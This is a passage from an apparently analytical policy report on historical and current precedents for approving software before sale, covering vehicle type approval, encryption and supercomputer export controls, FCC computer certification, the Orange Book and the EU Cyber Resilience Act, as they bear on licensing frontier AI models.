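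The second exception is the states' control of driverless cars. California requires a company to get permits before running them on public roads, and in October 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Such permits let a state refuse in advance to allow a company's vehicles on its roads, but they do not apply to driving software as such.

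### Type approval in Europe and Japan

The European Union, Japan, South Korea and many other countries use type approval, which is much closer to aircraft certification. A manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national authority, often after a private laboratory has tested it, and cannot sell the vehicle until the authority approves it. In the EU, a 2018 regulation applies this requirement to all new vehicles and their systems and components. The European Commission (2025) describes the regulation as incorporating the UN's vehicle rules.

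The UN rules come from an international agreement of 1958. Countries that apply a regulation under the agreement recognize one another's approvals, so a German approval can open the Japanese market. Three of the regulations deal directly with software:

| UN regulation | Subject | What the authority examines |
|---|---|---|
| No. 155 | Cybersecurity | How the company finds and manages security risks, and whether it has done so for this vehicle type |
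| No. 156 | Software updates | How the company plans, records and delivers updates, and how it identifies those that affect an approved feature |
| No. 157 | Automated lane keeping | Whether the car can drive itself in certain conditions and return control to the driver safely |

Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The other two regulations date from the same month. Those two are unusual because the authority assesses the company's procedures before it approves any vehicle. For instance, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management and must renew it at least every three years.

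Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer can send out an update without a new approval if the update doesn't change the approved features. If it changes one of them, such as how the car brakes for obstacles, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. The FDA's change control plans instead let a company get certain changes accepted in advance.

Type approval therefore meets the same four conditions as aircraft certification. A car may contain Linux, and the authority may learn something about how the manufacturer maintains it, but the authority decides whether to approve the car, not Linux.

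### The global rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving, at least in defined conditions. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted the same requirements in two votes because two international agreements cover different groups of countries.

The first vote approved a regulation under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognize each other's approvals. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected timeline of about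 a month, which does not fit the treaty procedure.

The second vote created a "global technical regulation" under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. This version does not bind manufacturers in a country until that country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says members are expected to begin that process, and to explain in writing if they decide they cannot adopt the rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported in May that the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force.

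Both versions require a safety case. A manufacturer might claim that its robotaxi avoids pedestrians at night on the streets where it operates. The manufacturer would have to argue that it had covered the situations the car could reasonably meet there, and back this with evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Under the 1958 version, an approval authority reviews the case before the vehicle can go on sale. The system has to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human.

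According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Advocates of AI licensing could learn from this that a regulator can still require an organized argument for safety, and judge whether it holds up, when there are too many possible situations to test. The approach works partly because the manufacturer has to state where and when the system is designed to drive, such as on motorways in dry weather. A general-purpose model has no equivalent boundary unless its developer or a regulator imposes one.

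American car makers supported the new rules internationally but objected at home to a central part of them, the review before deployment. In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry's main lobby, accepted the safety case as a useful tool. But it argued that such a review is "fundamentally a type-approval mechanism", which the American system lacks and NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical staff to run. The Alliance would prefer the agency to audit manufacturers' documents and concentrate on vehicles already in use.

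The Alliance has an obvious interest in avoiding approval, but its description of American law matches NHTSA's own. Its technical complaints also deserve weight. It says that nobody has agreed on how to measure a competent and careful driver, and that a duty to consider every "reasonably foreseeable" situation could be endless. It is harder to judge the Alliance's claim that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess such safety cases in full depth. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles already requires manufacturers to document that their systems are free of unreasonable risk, but that does not show that the authorities' reviews are thorough.

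Even an approved system may not be allowed to drive everywhere. The UN regulation does not automatically open public roads to driverless vehicles, and individual countries still issue the approvals (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

### Approving a component before its product exists

Aircraft and car makers buy components from suppliers who want to sell the same software to many customers. Examining an operating system from scratch for every aircraft would be wasteful. Both industries partly avoid this kind of repetition by assessing the component against an assumed context. The supplier writes down how it expects others to use the component, and within what limits, and the assessment holds only if a later product fits that description.

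The FAA's advisory circular *Reusable Software Components* (2004) sets out a voluntary procedure for reusing components such as operating systems, software libraries and communication protocols. A supplier states which DO-178B objectives it has met fully, partly or not at all, what it has assumed, and what work remains. If the FAA approves the first aircraft or piece of equipment that uses the component, it sends the supplier an acceptance letter. Later projects can reuse the component without another FAA review of its data, provided the component is unchanged, the new use stays within the letter's limits and no new safety concern arises.

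An early letter covered a module that compresses speech in a Collins aircraft radio, first certified on a Delta Boeing 737. The module was accepted at Level C. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) noted that moving it to different hardware would mean repeating some of the work. LynuxWorks later announced that its LynxOS-178 was the first embedded operating system covered by one of these letters.

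The company that builds the component into a product, known as the integrator, still has plenty to do. It must:

- confirm that each of the supplier's assumptions is true of the new system;
- check timing and memory use on the actual computer;
- test how the component exchanges data and control with the rest of the software;
- analyse the component's known faults and their possible effects on this aircraft;
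- report problems in service to the supplier and the FAA.

Unused functions are a common problem because a component built for many customers usually contains features that a given customer doesn't need. The integrator has to make sure those features stay off.

The car industry has a similar arrangement under ISO 26262, its voluntary standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. The standard calls such a component a "safety element out of context". A supplier of braking software might assume that the finished car will have a second, independent way to stop. The car maker must check this assumption, and if it is false, one of the two companies must change the design or show that the difference does not matter. The assessor here is often a private company, such as TÜV Rheinland, which has certified a version of the QNX operating system to the standard's highest safety level.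 QNX does not need a public authority's permission to sell it.

The FAA's letter comes closer to a precedent, since a public authority looks at an operating system and records a decision about it. But the FAA issues the letter only after a finished product has passed, and a supplier can sell its software without the letter. The circular also tells FAA staff to stress that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project".

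A regulator could try something similar with frontier models by examining a model once and letting the makers of medical or financial products rely on part of the result. The FDA's idea of a voluntary master file is similar. This approach would work less well for a chat assistant that a developer offers directly to the public, because no separate integrator would check the assumptions. The developer could check them itself, but it would first have to describe what millions of people will use the assistant for, and a description broad enough to be accurate would give a regulator very little to check.

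## Were computers or general-purpose software licensed before AI?

Device, aircraft and car regulators judge finished products, so they don't approve operating systems on their own. Other agencies have dealt with computing more directly. US export officials licensed encryption and fast computers, the radio regulator tested home computers for interference, and the National Security Agency (NSA) graded operating systems for security. France went further and required permission to supply or use encryption inside the country.

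### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War it mattered mainly to soldiers, diplomats and spies. The US government put it on the Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. By the mid-1990s companies were building encryption into browsers, email programs and operating systems so that people could shop and bank online.

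In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that control of encryption, except for products designed for military use, be transferred to the Commerce Department (Clinton 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order into effect on 30 December. Companies then needed a Commerce licence to send controlled encryption anywhere except Canada. The bureau and other agencies decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, and the bureau told exporters to allow 40 days.

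The bureau said it controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", not because of any ideas the code might express. Device law depends on what the seller claims, but the encryption rules covered a browser because of what it could do, even if its maker advertised it only for reading the news.

Officials measured that capability mostly by the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to guess as a 40-bit key. In 1997 the rules were roughly as follows:

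| Key length | Possible keys | How a US company could export mass-market software |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | After a one-time review, which could take as little as seven days |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | After a review, if the company also committed itself to key recovery |
| 128 bits | About 3 followed by 38 zeros | With a licence decided case by case, unless the product had key recovery |

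Key recovery lets officials with legal authority read encrypted messages without the user's help or knowledge. The Clinton administration hoped to make it standard worldwide, and offered companies permission to export 56-bit encryption products as an incentive. In return, a company had to submit a plan for developing or selling key-recovery products and renew its permission every six months. The offer was due to end after 1998.

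### Two editions of the same browser

Netscape, then the leading browser maker, produced an edition with 128-bit encryption for North America and a weaker 40-bit edition for the rest of the world. An American shop could sell the 128-bit edition without anyone's permission, but a customer in Germany normally got the 40-bit one. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by the 40-bit system in about eight days, using spare computing time at his laboratories.

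The export rules also affected people in the United States. Under the bureau's definition, putting encryption software on a public website counted as exporting it unless the company took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. Americans had to confirm their location before they could download the browser with strong encryption, so many settled for the weaker version.

Some of the damage lasted much longer. Websites and browsers kept supporting the weak keys so they could communicate with older software. In March 2015, 15 years after the rules that produced those keys became obsolete, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which made modern browsers use export-grade keys that an attacker could break.

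### Why Washington relaxed the rules

Clinton's 1996 order tried to head off the obvious objection that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. It declared that exports might harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad. But American companies still had to compete with those products, and the keys permitted for export were becoming easier to break. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

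At the end of 1998, a rule in the Federal Register (1998) allowed exports of stronger encryption to some customers after a technical review. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to non-government customers in almost every country once the bureau had reviewed the product. Companies could also sell "retail" products to foreign governments. The bureau's list of retail products included "general purpose operating systems" and applications using SSL, the protocol that browsers then used to secure web pages.

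The procedure had become much less like approval. A company could start exporting to non-government customers 30 days after filing a complete request, unless the bureau told it otherwise. The bureau wrote that the review was meant to classify products and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction", though it could suspend a company's eligibility for withholding information. A programmer who published source code openly could usually skip the review by sending officials the web address or a copy.

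The bureau said the new policy would give US companies "new opportunities to sell their products in the global marketplace" while serving law enforcement and national security. It also promised to protect American exporters if the European Union let encryption move freely within its borders. In October the Bureau of Export Administration's second *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) dropped the 30-day wait for exports to EU members and eight other countries. Meanwhile, the government was fighting lawsuits by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, who argued that source code was protected speech.

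In June 2002 the renamed Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) still wanted to review mass-market products with encryption keys longer than 64 bits. In 2010 it ended the 30-day wait for less sensitive products.

Until 2000, companies needed permission from a US authority to export ordinary browsers and operating systems with strong encryption, and it could refuse. This history weakens the argument from precedent against AI licensing, though opponents can fairly say that the controls left ordinary people less secure and failed to keep strong encryption from spreading. The controls' main weakness as a precedent for approving AI models is that they did not restrict sales within the US. The government still has export powers, and in June 2026 it issued an export control order on Anthropic's models.

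### France required permission at home

France also controlled encryption within its borders. Article 28 of a telecommunications law of December 1990, which Uszynski (1994) translated for an internet mailing list, covered the "supply, export, or use" of encryption in hardware or software. People only had to file a declaration for tools that just authenticated a message or protected it from tampering, but they needed the prime minister's prior authorisation for tools that kept messages secret.

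PGP, a free program for encrypting email, first appeared in 1991. An American could give a copy to someone else in the United States without permission, but in France both the supplier and the recipient would have needed it.

France loosened these rules in stages. Delcros (1998) explained in *Conditions for Authorising the Encrypting of Telecommunications* that an act of July 1996 and a decree of February 1998 sorted encryption into three groups, one requiring no formalities, one a declaration and one an authorisation. The government also wanted people who used strong encryption to deposit their keys with a third party, from which officials could obtain them.

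France loosened its rules in March 1999. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, two decrees let people freely use encryption of up to 128 bits, although above 40 bits the producer, a supplier or an importer generally had to declare the product first. The previous limit for free use was 40 bits. Tech Monitor reported that the government had also dropped the key-deposit requirement and planned instead to make people hand over readable copies of encrypted documents when the legal authorities demanded them.

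According to FSF France's *Cryptography and DCSSI*, free-software developers had to apply to DCSSI, the French government's computer security directorate, before supplying, importing or exporting encryption software. Parliament removed all restrictions on using encryption in 2004, but companies that supply it in France generally still have to file a declaration.

The French regime of the 1990s is very close to a full precedent. Nobody could supply the software in France without permission from a public authority, which could refuse. The regime also regulated users, which most proposals for licensing frontier models would not do.

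It remains unclear whether the regime covered general-purpose software. The 1990 law applied to tools designed to make information unintelligible or to reverse the process. PGP clearly fits that description, but it was designed mainly for encryption, even if users could encrypt anything they liked. A browser is a better example of general-purpose software, but a lawyer could argue that its encryption was only one component and that the law did not cover the rest. It is also unclear how strictly the authorities enforced the law against ordinary browsers and operating systems. An operating system without encryption needed no permission.

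France was unusual among democracies. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, found that people in the vast majority of countries could make, sell and use encryption freely. Most of the few countries with strong domestic controls had poor human rights records. Opponents of pre-market approval can therefore call the French rule an aberration, but they can't claim that no such rule existed.

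### Supercomputers and a moving threshold

The United States also controlled exports of fast computers because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A company needed a licence to export a machine if its rating exceeded the threshold for the destination country.

Computers improved so quickly that the thresholds soon became outdated. In January 1996 the government raised the threshold below which most computer exports needed no licence from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, according to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). For countries such as Russia and China, the threshold reached 28,000 in August 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to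 85,000, and a year later President George W. Bush announced an increase to 190,000. Presidents revised the controls seven times between 1993 and January 2002, and the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold.

Ordinary computers were becoming as fast as older supercomputers. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to need a licence for export to some countries. Apple made a television advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks.

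According to GAO, Congress's auditor, a Stanford study had concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much, become increasingly ineffective and damage the credibility of export controls in general.

However, the government did not always wait for ordinary machines to reach the threshold. To justify the increase to 190,000, the administration told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers of about that speed. GAO checked with the companies and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one, Unisys, was making such a server and that some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials had relied on what the industry told them and had not formally studied what foreign buyers could get elsewhere.

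GAO also found that officials and companies considered MTOPS an outdated measure of performance. The State Department argued that countries could get around the limits by linking smaller computers, while a Defense Department analysis concluded that linked computers could not do everything a single fast one could. Some AI licensing proposals would decide which models need a license by the amount of computing used to train them. They could face a similar problem if developers learn to get the same capability from less computing.

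The supercomputer controls are a weaker precedent than the encryption controls because they covered hardware rather than software, and because American customers could buy the fastest machines without a licence.

### Radio noise from personal computers

Within the United States, the government did require approval of general-purpose computers, but only because they caused radio interference. Electronic circuits give off radio waves, and early personal computers gave off enough to spoil a neighbour's television picture. *Waves Of Interference* (Smith, 2025) traces the rules to the popularity of CB radio, which had already caused many complaints about interference. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, acted in September 1979.

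The FCC required a home computer's radio emissions, measured three metres away, to stay below 100 to 200 microvolts per metre, depending on the frequency. According to GAO, the manufacturer tested the machine and sent the FCC an application with a test report, a fee and sometimes the machine itself. It could not sell the computer until the FCC certified it. *RFI changes proposed* (1995), a bulletin from ARRL, the national association for amateur radio, put the wait for certification at 35 days or more.

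The rules helped end production of at least one popular computer, Radio Shack's TRS-80 Model I. It came as several boxes joined by cables, and *Why was the Model I discontinued?*, an article on a hobbyist site, explains that the boxes and cables all acted as antennas. Radio Shack could not easily fix this without redesigning the whole system, so it replaced the Model I with the Model III, which put most of the parts in one case.

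The FCC judged one hazard, which a laboratory could measure with standard equipment. It didn't matter whether the buyer wanted to write letters, run a business or break into a bank's network. This made the decision fairly easy even though nobody could list everything a computer might do.

The FCC's *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedures for Digital Devices* (1996) replaced certification for personal computers with a declaration by the manufacturer or supplier, based on tests at an accredited laboratory. Companies no longer had to wait for FCC approval before selling a new model, though the FCC could still ask for test data or a sample machine afterwards. It expected the change to save the industry about $250 million a year, get products to market faster and give the same protection against interference.

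For about 15 years, Americans could not buy a new home computer without FCC certification. This requirement met every condition for a precedent except that it covered hardware, not software. Opponents of licensing should therefore avoid the broader claim that governments have never required approval of general-purpose computing tools.

### Security ratings for operating systems

The NSA came closer to judging general-purpose software itself. In August 1983 its computer security centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is the fullest account here. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran Microsoft's programme for developing secure software, so he knew the process from both sides but was not neutral.

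The Orange Book set out classes from D, the lowest, to A1. Most companies aimed for C2. A C2 system had to make users log in individually, let them control who could read their files, and keep a record of security-related events. It also had to stop one user from recovering another's deleted data.

Any company could sell an unrated operating system to the public. The pressure to get a rating came from a 1987 policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2-rated systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". According to Lipner, most large vendors had their standard products evaluated, so a government customer could hardly buy a commercial operating system that had not been. The NSA's centre completed only two or three evaluations a year from 1984 to 1989. The number peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the slogan's deadline.

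Vendors and evaluators often disagreed about what the criteria meant. IBM expected a C2 rating for RACF, a security product for its mainframes, but in 1984 it got only C1, apparently because RACF did not keep old deleted data out of new files. IBM's engineers thought that control would slow the system too much. Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about which parts of a system needed access controls. In 1988 a contributor to the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded design documents that, according to Lipner, the Orange Book did not require for the lower classes.

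An evaluation could also take so long that a newer version went on sale before it finished. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in July 1995, two months after its successor, NT 3.51, had gone on sale. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview*, written after that rating, said that the evaluation had started three years earlier and that the networking phase was still going on. The evaluated version of NT 3.5 had to run with its networking and floppy disk drive disabled, according to a report from The Register that Linux Today reposted as *NT scales C2 security heights*.

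The next rating, unlike the previous one, covered networked machines, but it came late in the product's life. Microsoft (1999) announced on 6 December 1999 that Windows NT 4.0 had received a C2 rating, after evaluators had examined all of its source code. NT 4.0 had been on sale since the summer of 1996, and Windows 2000 replaced it about ten weeks after the announcement. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* quotes an NSA official who welcomed a rating for the current service pack, so the evaluators had at least kept up with Microsoft's patches.

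Two Windows releases do not establish how often other companies' products were out of date by the time they passed, but complaints about delay were not limited to Microsoft. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective blog post, describes an in-depth process that "took far too long".

Even a general-purpose product's rating applied only in a narrow context. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* specifies one service pack, one extra patch and particular models of Compaq server. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* adds that no operating system is "C2 certified", because certification applies to one installation with its own hardware, software and surroundings. The FAA's rule for reusable components is similar.

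The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. By the time Lipner wrote, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results. At first its evaluations were much like the old ones and required the same heavy documentation. Meanwhile, independent researchers were finding security flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones.

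In March 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and decided to test specific features instead. That conclusion carries more weight than a vendor's complaint because it came from the officials who ran the evaluations. Lipner accepts that the Orange Book may have encouraged companies to add controls that are now standard, but he thinks it did more harm than good.

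The Orange Book is probably the best historical evidence for the practical case against licensing. Skilled evaluators with access to source code spent years on a single product, and their results were of limited use. Supporters of licensing can point out that the Orange Book was never a licensing system, so companies could sell a product first and seek a rating later. A mandatory system would have stopped people from using unevaluated products, but at the NSA's pace it would also have kept Windows NT 4.0 off the market for more than three years.

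### How the cases score

Every case involved a decision by a public authority. They differ on the other four conditions:

| Case | Before release? | Power to refuse? | General-purpose software itself? | Home market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption licences, until 2000 | Before export | Yes | Yes, if it contained encryption | No |
| US encryption reviews, from 2000 | Before export | Very limited | Yes, if it contained encryption | No |
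| French encryption authorisation, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Arguably, if it contained encryption | Yes |
| Supercomputer export licences | Before export | Yes | No, hardware | No |
| FCC certification of home computers | Yes | Yes | No, hardware | Yes |
| Orange Book and Common Criteria | Often after | A rating, but not a sale | Yes | Government purchases only |

The French rule is the only one that may meet all five conditions. It does if a browser counted as encryption software under the 1990 law, which would make "never" false. Otherwise "never" holds, but only narrowly.

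In all these cases, officials judged a general-purpose product by one property (key length, calculating speed, radio noise or a list of security features) and ignored most of what people could do with it. Key length and speed were easy to check, but as computers improved, the thresholds soon stopped separating dangerous products from ordinary ones. Radio noise was a better choice because the measurement stayed closely tied to the harm. Security was the broadest of these properties, and judging it caused the longest delays and the most argument.

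Opponents can therefore make the more careful claim that no government in these cases required approval of software based on everything it could do. Supporters of licensing may not need such a precedent, because a rule limited to security vulnerabilities, the danger Hassett had in mind, would resemble the encryption controls more than a general software licence.

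## Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act require checks on general-purpose software before sale?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect, even indirectly, to a device or network. This includes software sold on its own. Before a company sells a new spreadsheet, browser or operating system in the EU, it will have to show that the product meets the Act's requirements, which cover only security, and give it the CE mark.

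The Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation products because other EU laws already cover their security. It therefore applies mostly to software that never needed approval as part of a dangerous product. It covers phone apps and any server that the app's maker built and the app needs to work, but generally not websites that people simply visit.

The requirements cover how a company designs and maintains software. The software must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must protect data, keep out unauthorised users and give attackers as few ways in as possible. After the sale, the company must keep looking for flaws and provide free security updates.

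### When the rules start

The main rules apply from 11 December 2027, so no company has yet had to meet them. A product on the market by then is exempt unless its maker later changes it substantially.

The duty to report security problems began earlier, on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This duty also covers products that were on sale before the Act.

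The EU's efforts to simplify its digital laws had not changed these dates by the summer of 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. On the same day, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gave December 2027 as the starting date for the Cyber Resilience Act's main rules.

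### Who checks which products

The Act sorts products by how much damage a security flaw in them could do:

| Tier | Examples | Who assesses the product | When an outside body is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Spreadsheets, photo editors, most phone apps | The maker | Never |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, browsers, password managers | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards | If the maker departs from the standards, or none exist |
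| Important, class II | Hypervisors (which run several operating systems on one computer), firewalls | An outside body | Always, unless the product is open source |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body | Always, and the Commission can insist on an EU cybersecurity certificate |

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A product that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Following specifications from the Commission, or holding a suitable EU cybersecurity certificate, can create the same presumption.

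A product's main function determines its tier. An operating system that comes with a firewall is still in class I, and containing a small browser does not make a photo editor an important product.

The outside assessors, called notified bodies, are mostly private testing companies. EU governments authorise them after checking their competence and independence. If a product doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse to certify it and give detailed reasons. The maker can then fix the product or appeal. It would struggle to find a more lenient assessor, because notified bodies must share information about negative results with others that assess similar products.

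A company cannot lawfully sell a commercial firewall in the EU without a certificate. An operating system maker that cannot get a certificate can instead redesign its product to follow the harmonised standards and then assess it itself.

Government authorities mostly get involved after the sale. They can demand a company's technical file, order it to fix a product, or have the product withdrawn. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

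### Releasing an operating system

Suppose a company wants to release a new commercial operating system for desktop computers in 2028. If harmonised standards exist and the company follows them, it has to:

1. assess the cybersecurity risks, including those from foreseeable uses that it does not advertise;
2. check the components it took from others, such as an open-source program for compressing files, for known flaws and regular security updates;
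3. fix known exploitable vulnerabilities, choose secure default settings and, in general, make security updates install automatically unless the user opts out;
4. decide how long it will support the system, normally at least five years, and tell buyers the month and year when support ends;
5. assemble a technical file with the design, the risk assessment, the test results and a machine-readable list of the software's components;
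6. check the system against the Act's requirements and sign a declaration that it complies;
7. put the CE mark on the declaration or the product's website, and keep the file for at least ten years.

The company can then start selling. It doesn't have to send the file to anyone first or wait for an answer.

Unlike device law, the Act covers uses beyond those a seller claims. The company behind an operating system can manage this because it only has to consider security. It needs to know that people will open email attachments from strangers, but not what the attachments are about.

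Now suppose the company has invented its own way to control who can log in instead of following the standard. It must take this part of the assessment to a notified body of its choice and get the body's approval before release. Usually the body would examine the technical file and samples of critical parts, test whether the company's solution meets the requirement, and then issue or refuse a certificate. The company can instead have the body assess its whole quality system.

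Companies also need an outside assessment if there is no suitable standard to follow. If the standards for operating systems were not ready by December 2027, and there was no substitute for them, every company releasing a new proprietary operating system would need one. The European Union acknowledged this problem in the Act, saying that timely standards will help class I manufacturers avoid "bottlenecks and delays".

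### Updates and new versions

Operating systems change every few weeks, so repeating the whole assessment each time would be impractical. The Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which is a change that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the product.

A patch that closes a security hole doesn't normally count as a substantial modification, even if it changes how a function works, and neither does adding a language or redrawing the icons. A new feature may count if it gives attackers another way in, for instance by accepting a new kind of input. If it does count, the manufacturer must check compliance again and, where the rules require it, go back to the notified body. If another company makes a substantial modification and sells the result, it takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part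 it affected, or for the entire product if the change affects the security of the whole.

The boundary is unclear because almost any feature gives attackers something new to try. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance covers the question but is not binding. The Commission says the full document contains 67 practical examples.

Companies can also release unfinished versions that don't fully comply, for testing. They have to label these versions clearly and offer them only for as long as the testing requires, so a company that kept a popular product in "beta" for years would have trouble using this exception.

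### Open-source software

Anyone can read, change and redistribute the code of open-source software, and volunteers write much of it. The Commission's original proposal of September 2022 exempted open-source software only outside commercial activity, a condition many developers thought too vague. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe and other organisations warned in an open letter that the law could discourage open-source development. The Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python programming language, feared that it could become liable for companies' products that contained Python code.

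Legislators addressed many of these complaints in the final text. The Act exempts people who only contribute code to someone else's project, as well as open-source software whose maker does not monetise it. It treats foundations that support important projects as "stewards", which have lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and do not face fines.

A company that sells open-source software does have to comply, but it can assess the software itself, even for a class I or class II product, if it publishes the technical file. If two companies sold similar hypervisors, only the one that kept its code secret would need a notified body. This is presumably because outsiders can inspect the open version, although there is no guarantee that anyone competent will.

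Some of the burden may still reach volunteers indirectly. A manufacturer must check the open-source components it uses, and it may send questionnaires to the developers, who have no duty to answer. The Act tries to limit this by making the manufacturer responsible for the finished product and requiring it to share its fixes with whoever maintains the component. The Commission can also set up voluntary security attestations, so that many manufacturers can rely on one check.

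### The fear of delay

In November 2023 the heads of Siemens, Ericsson, Bosch and other companies warned that there were too few independent assessors, and that the resulting bottlenecks could disrupt supply chains. The companies had an interest in lighter rules, but the shortage was plausible, given how long the NSA's evaluators had taken to evaluate Windows.

The 2022 proposal put operating systems for desktops, servers and phones in class II, so a notified body would have had to assess every one. The final Act moved them to class I and gave companies three years to prepare instead of two. Governments only have to "strive to ensure" that enough notified bodies exist by 11 December 2026.

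Dozens of security experts raised a separate objection to the reporting duty in an open letter in October 2023. They argued that governments would accumulate information about unfixed flaws, and that spies or criminals might get hold of it. The final text lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, and requires strict security for information about unpatched flaws. This reduces the risk, but some remains because companies still have to report within 24 hours whether or not they have a fix.

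### How the Act scores

Whether the Act counts as a precedent for approving frontier models depends partly on the route a product takes. The two routes for a proprietary operating system score as follows:

| Condition | Follows harmonised standards | Does not follow them |
|---|---|---|
| A public authority decides | No, the maker does | No, a notified body does, and it is usually private |
| Before release | Yes | Yes |
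| Power to refuse | No | Yes |
| General-purpose software itself | Yes | Yes |
| Home market | Yes | Yes |

The second route fails only one condition, and how much that matters is debatable. Governments wrote the requirements, authorise the assessors and can punish a company that sells without the certificate, so a private notified body may feel much like a regulator to the company. But the company chooses and pays the body, which can only apply the Act's security requirements and has no general power to decide that a product would be bad for the public.

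The Act does contradict Perault's broad claim that governments regulate how technology is used, not how it is made. The EU will regulate how companies make nearly every program they sell there, including spreadsheets. These rules apply before sale, and general-purpose software is not exempt.

The Act also gives opponents of pre-market approval a good argument. When the EU extended such rules to ordinary software, it let makers assess most products themselves, and it backed away from compulsory outside assessment of operating systems before the law was finished. Legislators were willing to regulate software but seem to have concluded that checking all of it in advance would be too slow.

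The Act's narrow subject limits its usefulness to either side. An AI developer's chat app would probably count as an ordinary product, and the assessment would include the model on the developer's servers if the app could not work without it. The developer would have to consider whether attackers could break into the app or steal users' conversations, but would not have to show that the model refuses to help a user break into a hospital's network, which is closer to Hassett's concern. The EU's AI Act separately imposes transparency, reporting and systemic-risk duties on the largest general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

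The Commission could bring the Act closer to a full precedent without proposing a new law. It can add categories to the critical tier, which now contains only hardware, and require an EU cybersecurity certificate for them. A national authority normally issues or approves certificates at the highest level of assurance. To require certificates for operating systems, the Commission would have to show that essential services depend critically on them or that flaws in them could seriously disrupt supply chains, which would not be hard. It would also need a suitable certification scheme and an assessment of the effect on the market. The European Parliament or the member states' governments could still block the change.

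## Do China and India require approval of AI models before launch?

Since 2023, China has checked chatbots before they open to the public. In 2000, it had already told companies to register ordinary software before selling it, going further than the EU, which later backed away from compulsory outside checks on operating systems. India announced a permission requirement for some AI models in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later.

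### Registering ordinary software

The Ministry of Information Industry's *Administrative Measures for Software Products* took effect on 27 October 2000 and covered both domestic and imported software. It defined a software product as computer software provided to users, built into equipment or supplied as part of a technical service. Spreadsheets, browsers and operating systems fit that definition. Software that an organisation developed for its own use did not count.

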